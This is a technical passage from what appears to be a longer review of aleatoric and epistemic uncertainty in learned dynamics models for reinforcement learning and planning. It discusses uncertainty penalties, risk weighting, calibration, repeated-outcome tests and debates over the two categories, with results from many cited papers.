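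They measured how well each penalty ranked predictions by their true error. In one test, they trained the ensemble on one set of recordings and evaluated it on recordings from other policies. In the other, they trained policies without a penalty, selected those that exploited the model most, and replayed their simulated actions in the true simulator. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering:

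| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | Half-cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Disagreement | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The total was slightly better in every column. Lu and colleagues then ran an automatic search for the best penalty type, penalty strength, rollout length and number of networks on each of 12 datasets. The search selected a version of the total as the penalty for nine datasets, the predicted noise for three, and the distance between means for none.

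This is not a clean test of the split. The search could choose either the total variance or its square root, which gave the total two chances to do well. The largest distance between two networks also tends to grow with the size of the ensemble, which makes the strength of a penalty based on it harder to tune. A better control would use the variance of the networks' means, which is the law's epistemic part. Still, including predicted noise in the penalty did no obvious harm.

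The main reason is probably that these simulators are deterministic. The true noise is zero, so any noise the networks predict is really model error. Suppose the networks are too simple to reproduce the sudden change when a robot's foot hits the ground. Their predictions may all be wrong in the same way, so the epistemic part is small. But each network is also trained to output a large variance where its errors are often large, so the "aleatoric" part is large at that moment and correctly indicates model error.

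In *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) found that learned variance could reveal errors caused by a model's limited capacity, while methods that measure uncertainty about the weights did not do so reliably. Their results suggest that combining learned variance with an ensemble is more robust than using either alone.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) supports the same conclusion. It proposed using the largest predicted noise level as the penalty. On D4RL, this penalty performed about as well as one based on disagreement, and it performed better on tasks that required behaviour outside the recorded data. Both performed much better than no penalty.

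These benchmarks therefore cannot show the main disadvantage of penalising the total. In traffic, much of the predicted noise comes from other drivers, so penalising it would discourage a policy from entering a busy road that the model predicts well. Lu and colleagues note that research in this area had focused only on deterministic environments.

They also found that the penalties detected prediction errors better than they detected unfamiliar states. They measured detection as the probability that a randomly chosen problem case receives a higher penalty than a randomly chosen normal one. For the total standard deviation, this probability was 0.90 for the 10% of predictions with the largest errors and 0.79 for the 10% of states and actions furthest from the recordings. A model can be accurate on some unfamiliar states, and a policy may benefit from visiting them in simulation.

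Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, use this possibility. Their method, ORPO, trains two policies:

1. An exploring policy receives a bonus for uncertainty and generates simulated trajectories beyond the recorded data.
2. The program recalculates the rewards on those trajectories with an uncertainty penalty.
3. A second policy learns from these trajectories, the recordings and its own penalised simulations. This is the policy the method returns.

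The total score over 12 D4RL datasets rose from 610.0 with MOPO to 809.9 with ORPO. Zhai and colleagues also changed the algorithm that trains the final policy, but a separate comparison suggests the optimistic trajectories contributed to the gain.

The uncertainty measure combines epistemic and aleatoric spread, so the bonus rewards the exploring policy for finding either. This is reasonable in a deterministic simulator, where predicted noise can indicate something the model has failed to learn. In a noisy environment, the same bonus could lead the policy towards randomness, as a total-uncertainty bonus could in the windy maze. Too large a bonus was harmful even on D4RL, where the score on one walker dataset was 91.8 with a bonus weight of 0.01 but 8.6 with a weight of 1.

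### Deciding how much risk to accept

The split may not matter for a single decision with no opportunity to learn, because the predicted distribution of outcomes already includes both sources of uncertainty. A passenger cares about the chance of a crash, whether it comes from another driver's unpredictability or an error in the model.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, build an offline learning method on this idea. It draws simulated outcomes from a whole ensemble and gives extra weight to the bad ones. One way to do this is to judge an action by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. They show that if the networks' means and the noise are both normally distributed, and the value of the next state changes linearly with slope K, the variance of that value is

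K²(σ_A² + σ_E²),

where σ_A is the standard deviation of the noise and σ_E is the standard deviation of the networks' means. Only the sum matters. With K = 1, an action with σ_A = 2 and σ_E = 0 has a worst-10% average about 3.5 below its mean, and so does an action with σ_A = 0 and σ_E = 2.

Rigter and colleagues' method performed strongly on deterministic benchmarks and outperformed earlier risk-averse methods in noisy environments. The earlier methods use separate techniques for noise and unfamiliar states, so this result shows that one penalty can handle both, although the methods also differ in other ways.

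The split matters when a policy makes the same kind of decision many times. Suppose the cost of one trip has an aleatoric variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 1. The noise is independent from trip to trip, but an error in the model affects every trip. For one trip, the total variance is 5, and 20% of it is epistemic. For the average cost of 100 trips, the variance is 4/100 + 1 = 1.04, and 96% of it is epistemic. A fleet operator should therefore give the epistemic part more weight than a passenger would.

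Depeweg and colleagues' objective has separate weights for epistemic risk (β) and aleatoric risk (γ). Setting β equal to γ gives the ordinary penalty on total spread, so this experiment includes the right control for testing whether the split helps.

The policies were tested on two simulators. One is a public benchmark that imitates industrial machinery. Its 30,000 training transitions came from a policy that kept two of the three control settings mostly between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, which left much of their range unexplored. The other simulates a wind turbine and had only about 5,000 transitions, with little variation in the actions. Each policy's average cost in the true simulator was compared with its model bias, the squared difference between predicted and true expected costs.

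On the industrial benchmark, the policy that ignored risk had a high cost and a high model bias. In one example, its predicted and true costs began to diverge after about 20 steps. A policy that penalised only epistemic risk had similar predicted and true costs, and its true cost was lower. Policies with no penalty for noise (γ = 0) gave the best trade-offs between cost and model bias. The epistemic penalty also gave better trade-offs than a simpler penalty based on the distance to the nearest training data.

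On the wind turbine, by contrast, policies that strongly avoided noise (γ = 7.5) gave the best trade-offs. Depeweg and colleagues explain that turbulence has a large effect on the turbine's average cost in the noisy regions. Avoiding noise therefore improved average performance and made it more predictable.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that separate weights can help with risk, since the best weight on noise was zero in one system and large in the other. The evidence is stronger for the industrial benchmark, where policies with no weight on noise did better than those with equal weights. The best wind-turbine results cover several values of β, so it is less clear whether equal weights would have done as well there.

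This kind of comparison also favors the two-weight method, because equal weights are a special case of its objective. If an experimenter chooses the best weights after seeing the results, the method will almost always look at least as good as equal weights. A fairer test would choose the weights on one set of runs and compare the policies on another. This matters in practice because an operator who has only recorded data cannot try several policies on a real turbine to find the best γ.

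RAZER also penalises aleatoric risk, but we can learn less about the split from its experiments. In the maze, a planner that ignored uncertainty often tried the windy bridge and succeeded in 58% of runs. Vlastelica and colleagues raised success to as much as 96% with the noise penalty. If the penalty was too strong, the cube moved very slowly.

Both planners used a model trained on enough data from every part of the maze, so its epistemic uncertainty should have been small. A penalty on the total variance would therefore probably have produced similar behaviour. The split may have been useful earlier, when the agent was collecting the data.

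In another test, a robot arm had to move a box across a table while random disturbances loosened its grip over part of the route. The penalised planner slid the box along the table and lifted it only where the grip was reliable, which kept the drop rate below 20%. This test and one with a four-legged robot used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model, so there was no model ignorance to separate from the noise. A further test used a learned model for a half-cheetah whose actions became noisy at high speed. The noise penalty helped it earn higher rewards sooner, but the comparison was again with a planner that ignored uncertainty.

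To enforce safety limits, Vlastelica and colleagues deliberately combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Their method, RAZER, estimates the probability that a robot will enter a forbidden region and adds a large penalty if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With RAZER, a four-legged robot almost always stayed out of the forbidden region but reached its targets less accurately.

The estimate should include both parts. For example, suppose a car is predicted to pass 2 metres from a barrier, with aleatoric and epistemic variances of 0.5 square metres each. If the total distribution is normal, the probability of hitting the barrier is about 2.3%. A planner that counted only the noise would estimate 0.2% and could accept a manoeuvre that is ten times as dangerous as it appears.

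## What does the split tell a system about its own reliability?

A planner that relies on a forward model needs to know how wrong the predictions could be. For one output at a given state and action, let y be the true outcome, μ₀ its mean and V₀ its variance. Let f̄ be the model's average prediction over networks and latent samples. By the same identity that explains blurred predictions, the expected squared error of f̄ is

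E[(y − f̄)²] = V₀ + (μ₀ − f̄)².

No prediction can remove the noise V₀, but a better model could reduce (μ₀ − f̄)². In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) call this reducible error the excess risk and argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should estimate it.

In the law of total covariance, the aleatoric part Vₐ can serve as an estimate of V₀, and the epistemic part Vₑ as an estimate of (μ₀ − f̄)². But Vₑ depends only on how much the networks differ from each other, not on μ₀, so using it this way requires an assumption that connects the networks to the real system.

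### The assumption behind the epistemic part

Suppose the real system behaves exactly like one network whose weights θ₀ are a random draw from the approximate posterior. Then μ₀ is a random draw from the networks' mean predictions, and its expected squared distance from f̄ is the variance of those predictions, Vₑ. This assumption lets Depeweg and colleagues equate epistemic risk with expected model bias.

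If every dropout mask predicts 1 and the true mean is 3, the epistemic part is 0, but the squared error from bias is 4. This could not happen if the true function were a draw from the same distribution as the masked networks, because it would also predict 1, but that assumption can fail without any sign in the model's output.

Even when the assumption holds, Vₑ is only an average over possible real systems. If the networks' predictions are normally distributed, the squared distance is less than half of Vₑ about 52% of the time and more than four times Vₑ about 5% of the time. Averaging over many states may not help, because the errors all come from the same real system. In the steering example, the variance of the unknown drift was 0.01. If the car's true drift differs from the average by 0.2, the squared one-step error is 0.04 in every state, four times the epistemic part.

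### Bias can look like noise

The missing error is often included in the aleatoric part. When a network learns to output its own noise variance, the variance that best fits the data is the average squared difference between outcomes and predictions, V₀ + (μ₀ − f̄)². If V₀ is 0.5 in the example above, the network learns a variance of 4.5. This total is correct, but all of it is labeled as noise, even though 4 of the 4.5 comes from a wrong prediction. A latent variable can have a similar effect, as described earlier.

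Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrate this in *Position* with a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. They fitted an ensemble of ten networks that each output a mean and a variance. On the left, the networks missed the oscillations in the same way, so the epistemic estimate stayed low and the aleatoric estimate was far too high, although nearly all of the error was reducible. This is probably also why predicted noise worked as a penalty in the deterministic robot simulators.

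The ensemble also missed part of the variance. Its members started from different random weights but shared one dataset, so their disagreement could not reflect how the predictions would change with a different sample. To measure the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble and every other method they tested, including ensembles trained on resampled data, gave epistemic estimates lower than the variance across these 200 networks.

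Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty. This is a sensible warning, but the estimate can also be too high. In the one-weight example, the dropout variance was about 360 times the exact Bayesian variance after 1,000 data points.

Ensembles can also overestimate model ignorance. Young analyses linear models with more weights than data points, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Training leaves each member's random starting weights unchanged in the directions that the data do not determine. Doubling the scale of the starting weights therefore quadruples the variance between members, even though the data are the same and the fit is equally good. In experiments with 60 weights and 20 data points, the measured variance matched the predicted variance with a median error of 1.9%. It matched the exact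 Bayesian variance only when the starting scale equalled the scale of the prior.

### What each combination warrants

If both estimates are roughly right, their combination suggests what the system should do:

| Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Proceed | A familiar, empty stretch of road |
| Low | High | Act cautiously | A familiar merge with unpredictable drivers |
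| High | Low | Gather data | A new but quiet onramp |
| High | High | Defer to a person or a safe fallback | Dense traffic through unfamiliar roadworks |

Whether an epistemic variance counts as high depends on the decision being made. A variance of 0.25 square metres is a standard deviation of half a metre, which matters when the car will pass 1 metre from a barrier but hardly matters when it will pass 10 metres away.

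At the familiar merge, the car can leave a larger gap, or its designers can add an input such as the turn signal.

Gathering data works best when the noise is low. If the networks' predictions and the noise are normally distributed and the noise variance is known, reducing the epistemic variance to a tenth of its starting value takes about 9Vₐ/Vₑ observations. With Vₑ = 1 and Vₐ = 0.1, one observation is enough, but with Vₐ = 4 it takes 36. When both variances are high, learning is slow and the current prediction is poor, so deferring makes more sense than experimenting. A moving car usually cannot collect data before it has to act, so it needs to drive cautiously on the new onramp too and save the recording for later training.

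Young's two-region example showed that high epistemic uncertainty does not identify which data to collect. In a noisy version, the hidden bit sets the probability of the outcome in the second region to either 10% or 90%. If only one observation in 10,000 comes from that region, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 observations.

"Proceed" is the riskiest of the four responses, because it relies on the model having no undetected errors.

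### When low uncertainty is misleading

A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights reproduces the true dynamics. Suppose a car takes v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, and a model fits stopping distance as a straight-line function of speed. With unlimited data spread evenly from 10 to 30 metres per second, every network learns the same line, so the epistemic part is zero. At 30 metres per second the line predicts 83 metres, but the car takes 90, a squared error of 44 square metres. If the model has a single noise level, it also learns an aleatoric variance of 8.9 square metres, although the braking is deterministic.

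Flexible neural networks reduce this problem but do not remove it. Lahlou and colleagues explain that regularisation, early stopping and limited computing time all restrict which functions training can reach. A network may therefore never learn the true dynamics, even if it can represent them.

Low uncertainty can also mislead when an unfamiliar situation produces a familiar input. The highway model receives only rectangles, so an ambulance with its siren on would produce the same input as any other van, and the networks would make the same predictions with the same two uncertainties. The same loss of information can happen inside a network if its early layers turn an unfamiliar image into familiar features. It can also happen during a rollout, as Berger and colleagues found when latent predictions drifted towards familiar states.

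Changed dynamics are harder still to detect. Both parts depend only on the state, the action and the trained networks, so neither changes if the brakes wear out and the inputs do not show it. Charpentier and colleagues propose that epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment, and they include altered dynamics among their tests. But when only the dynamics change, the estimate can rise only after the agent reaches unfamiliar states.

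A system can detect a change such as worn brakes by comparing its predictions with what happens. It divides each squared error by the predicted total variance and averages the results over recent steps. The average should be close to 1. If the predicted variance is 0.25 m² and the worn brakes shift every outcome by 1 metre, the average rises to about 5, provided the errors are otherwise as predicted. Over 20 independent steps with normally distributed errors, the average normally has a standard error of about 0.3, so the change would be obvious. The check does not identify the cause, and it works only after the model has made mistakes.

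### Coverage checks only the total

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals, is a common test of uncertainty estimates. A model is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. To correct a dynamics model that fails this test, *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) trains a second model on held-out transitions. The second model converts each predicted probability into the frequency observed in those transitions.

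With recalibration, Malik and colleagues matched the best previous performance on the simulated half-cheetah using half as much data. They also tested an agent that repeatedly chooses between options and assumes that rewards are linear in its inputs. When this assumption was true, recalibration made almost no difference, and the total reward was 1,210 with or without it. On Census, a real dataset, recalibration raised the reward from 208 to 604. It therefore seems most useful when the model is misspecified.

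Recalibration changes the whole predicted distribution, so it cannot show whether the aleatoric or the epistemic variance was wrong. Suppose a model predicts an aleatoric variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 1, but held-out data show that the total should be 10. The correct values could be 8 and 2, or 4 and 6. Coverage would be the same in both cases, although in the second the model's epistemic variance is too low by a factor of six.

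A model can be perfectly calibrated when its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is almost zero and the true value is large. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the two-region problem with the hidden bit. The best forecast for the second region without knowing the bit is 50%. As training progressed, every network approached that forecast, and the ensemble's estimate of mutual information fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the true value remained 0.3681. A 50% forecast is calibrated because the two values of the bit are equally likely, so no coverage test would detect the error.

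### Testing the parts with repeated outcomes

To test the parts separately, an experimenter needs more than one outcome from the same state and action. Two are enough if the test covers many states. If y₁ and y₂ are independent outcomes, then

- ½(y₁ − y₂)² averages to the true noise variance V₀, and
- (y₁ − f̄)(y₂ − f̄) averages to the squared error of the mean, (μ₀ − f̄)².

The product works because the noise in y₁ is unrelated to the noise in y₂ and cancels on average. When every mask predicts 1, the epistemic estimate is zero. If the true mean is 3, the product averages 4, which shows that the estimate is too low. Averaged over many states, the two quantities should match the average aleatoric and epistemic parts. The experimenter can also group states by predicted uncertainty and check each group.

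A simulator can produce several outcomes from the same state by returning to a saved state and running again with new random numbers. Lahlou and colleagues point out that laboratories similarly repeat biological experiments to measure their noise. Traffic recordings, however, contain only one outcome for each state. An experimenter could compare outcomes from similar states instead, but this would count real differences between those states as noise.

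The result also depends on what the simulator restores. In the earlier merging example, cars moved 0 or 4 metres sideways with equal probability, and the model correctly predicted a mean of 2. If the simulator restores only the positions and velocities and redraws each driver's intention, the test gives a noise variance of 4 and no bias. If it also restores the intention, both outcomes in a pair are always the same, so the noise variance is 0 and the squared error is 4. To test a forward model with fixed inputs, the simulator should redraw everything the inputs leave out.

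### Training a model to predict pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated outcomes for training as well as testing. Its model predicts two independent outcomes for the same input and is given the first when predicting the second. The first outcome provides no useful information if the model has already learned the correct probabilities, so a change in the second prediction shows that it had not fully learned them.

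Suppose a model cannot distinguish coins that land heads 90% of the time from coins that land heads 10% of the time, and both types are equally common. It predicts heads with probability 0.5. After one head, the coin is probably of the first type, and the probability of a second head rises to 0.82. The estimated epistemic variance is

0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16,

which is the true squared error, since 0.5 differs from both 0.9 and 0.1 by 0.4. For a fair coin, the probability stays at 0.5 and the estimate is zero.

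Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated when predicting pairs, its epistemic variance equals its actual squared error on average. This property, which they call second-order calibration, also limits the error for individual inputs. When the estimated variance is 0.0005, for example, the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one in at least 95% of cases.

They tested the method on small photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled, so the true distribution of labels was known fairly precisely. A harder version added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares the predicted epistemic variance with the actual squared error, averaged over eight training runs:

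| Method | Predicted, original | Actual, original | Predicted, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, modified network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its epistemic estimate did not change. The pair estimates rose with the error. This is strong evidence that ensemble disagreement can miss errors that repeated outcomes reveal, although the task was image classification and the training and test images came from the same distribution.

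In another experiment, closer to planning, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew where the ice was unsafe. The agent could see the unsafe patch only half the time. Both demonstrations in each training pair had the patch in the same place, so the method treated uncertainty about its location as model ignorance. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake and kept routes around it. A standard imitator would have crossed at random.

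Pairs of outcomes measure only the average squared error, so they cannot distinguish frequent small errors from rare large ones. Suppose one forward model is wrong by 0.1 metres in every state, while another is wrong by 1 metre in 1% of states and correct elsewhere. Both have an average squared error of 0.01. With four outcomes per state, multiplying their four differences from f̄ and averaging the product over states gives the average fourth power of the error, which is 0.0001 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. Higher-order calibration extends the pair test to larger groups of outcomes in this way, but it needs more repetitions.

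### Learning curves

Another test is to plot learning curves. The experimenter trains the model on, say, 10%, 30% and 100% of the data and measures both parts on the same held-out states. The epistemic part should fall at about the same rate as the excess error, and the aleatoric part should stay roughly constant. If the aleatoric part also falls, it probably included some reducible error. A fixed dropout rate fails this test in simple models, as an earlier section showed.

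A falling estimate can still be wrong, since the disagreement in Young's ensembles fell during training while the true uncertainty stayed the same. A correct estimate can also rise with new data. Suppose a hidden bit and an outcome are independent coin flips, so knowing the bit would not help to predict the outcome. If a sensor then reports whether the two match, knowing the bit would reveal the outcome, and the mutual information between them rises from 0 to 0.69 nats. In a less artificial example, Young found that the mutual information rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of observations grew from 2 to 32.

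Young turns this into a statistical test. If data from the training distribution cannot identify the hidden quantity, the true epistemic term cannot fall as such data accumulate, so a significant fall shows that the data are informative. The test was correct in all 20 trials, ten with informative data and ten without. But it needs the exact epistemic term, which is available only in simulated problems with a known prior. A flat curve is ambiguous, because slow learning can look the same as no learning.

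### Predicting the error directly

Instead of inferring error from disagreement, a program can learn it from past mistakes. In Lahlou and colleagues' method, a second network learns to predict the main model's squared error, or another loss, on data that the main model did not train on. Subtracting an estimate of the noise leaves an estimate of the excess risk:

u(x) = e(x) − a(x),

where e(x) is the predicted error and a(x) is the noise. Unlike disagreement, this estimate includes bias that all the networks share. The second network can also take the disagreement between networks and the density of the training data as inputs. It could therefore learn, for example, that a certain level of dropout variance usually goes with a much smaller error.

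To evaluate the method, Lahlou and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of animals and vehicles, then used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. They measured the rank correlation between each uncertainty estimate and the actual error. They also measured how well each estimate separated familiar from unfamiliar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Rank correlation with error | Detecting unfamiliar images |
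|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| Direct error prediction | 0.426 | 0.933 |

Direct prediction and the ensemble detected unfamiliar images equally well, but direct prediction ranked the errors better, a difference that measuring detection alone would have missed. Its rank correlation of 0.426 is still moderate. The error predictor is also a neural network, and it can be wrong in situations unlike the main model's failures in its training data. To add unfamiliar inputs to that data, Lahlou and colleagues trained temporary models without some of the classes and recorded the models' errors on the missing ones.

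This experiment ignored label noise, but traffic is too noisy for that. The noise estimate should come from repeated outcomes, not from the forward model's own aleatoric part. In the example where bias raised the learned noise variance from 0.5 to 4.5, the predicted error would also be 4.5, so subtracting the learned variance from it would give an excess risk of zero. Without repeated outcomes, a cautious system can use the whole predicted error as an upper bound on the excess risk.

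### Are the two estimates separate in practice?

Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) questioned whether current methods separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty at all. According to Jiménez and colleagues' summary of this work, the decompositions can produce highly correlated estimates of the two. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites the same work and a study by de Jong and colleagues as reason to doubt that the two are cleanly separable in high-capacity models.

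Sampling alone can cause such a correlation. With M fresh latent samples per mask, the uncorrected epistemic estimate includes Vₐ/M. Even if the true epistemic variance were the same in every state, the expected estimate would correlate perfectly with the noise variance. The bias correction described earlier removes this cause, but it does not remove the effect of bias on the learned noise.

The noise and epistemic parts can be highly correlated even when the split works, because the true quantities may also be correlated. Difficult merges, for example, could be both noisy and rare in the recordings. A better test is to compare states with similar measured noise and check whether those with a higher epistemic part also have a higher excess error. If they do not, the epistemic part adds nothing useful to the noise estimate.

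### Are two categories enough?

Some critics object to the categories themselves, partly because the boundary between noise and model ignorance depends on the chosen inputs, as the turn signal example showed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss. This limitation is manageable for a forward model because the designer can state the inputs and the data source.

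The meaning of "epistemic" is harder to settle. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from large language models, contrasts definitions based on disagreement with those based on how many models remain possible. Suppose half the networks are certain that a driver will merge and half that the driver will stay. The mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. If the networks' merging probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mutual information is 0.19 nats. By the other definition, the even spread represents the greatest ignorance because it rules nothing out. The epistemic term in the variance split also follows the disagreement definition, with a value of 0.25 for the two groups and 0.08 for the even spread.

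*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use these two terms for too many different concepts, and proposes defining each quantity by the decision it is meant to support. For a forward model, this would mean reporting the expected error of the prediction separately from the expected benefit of new data. The two can differ greatly. In the stopping-distance example, the error at high speed is large, but more data would not reduce it unless the designer also changed the model.

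Other proposals add categories. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. The highway model's plain rectangles are a choice of this kind, and its networks cannot disagree about that choice because they all share it. Jiménez and colleagues would instead divide epistemic uncertainty by its source: the limits of the model class, systematic errors from training, the particular sample of data, randomness in training, and differences between training and test conditions. This would help developers choose a remedy, but a single trained ensemble does not provide enough information to estimate all five.

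Young argues that working systems have the literal definition of epistemic uncertainty built into them. A program that requests more data from the usual source whenever this uncertainty is high relies on that data to reduce it, whatever its designers believe. Young is anticipating a reply to the critics, that few researchers take the simple definitions literally and most would probably accept that epistemic uncertainty is reducible only in principle, by some kind of data.

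Another reply is to keep the two categories as working definitions. *JUCAL*, which calibrates both parts jointly for classifiers, defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of outcomes given the inputs. This definition is precise enough for a forward model and can be tested against repeated outcomes. The critics' strongest objection is more to the estimates than to the terms. Any definition of epistemic uncertainty based on disagreement between networks misses errors they all share, so a system has to look for those errors by comparing its predictions with real outcomes.
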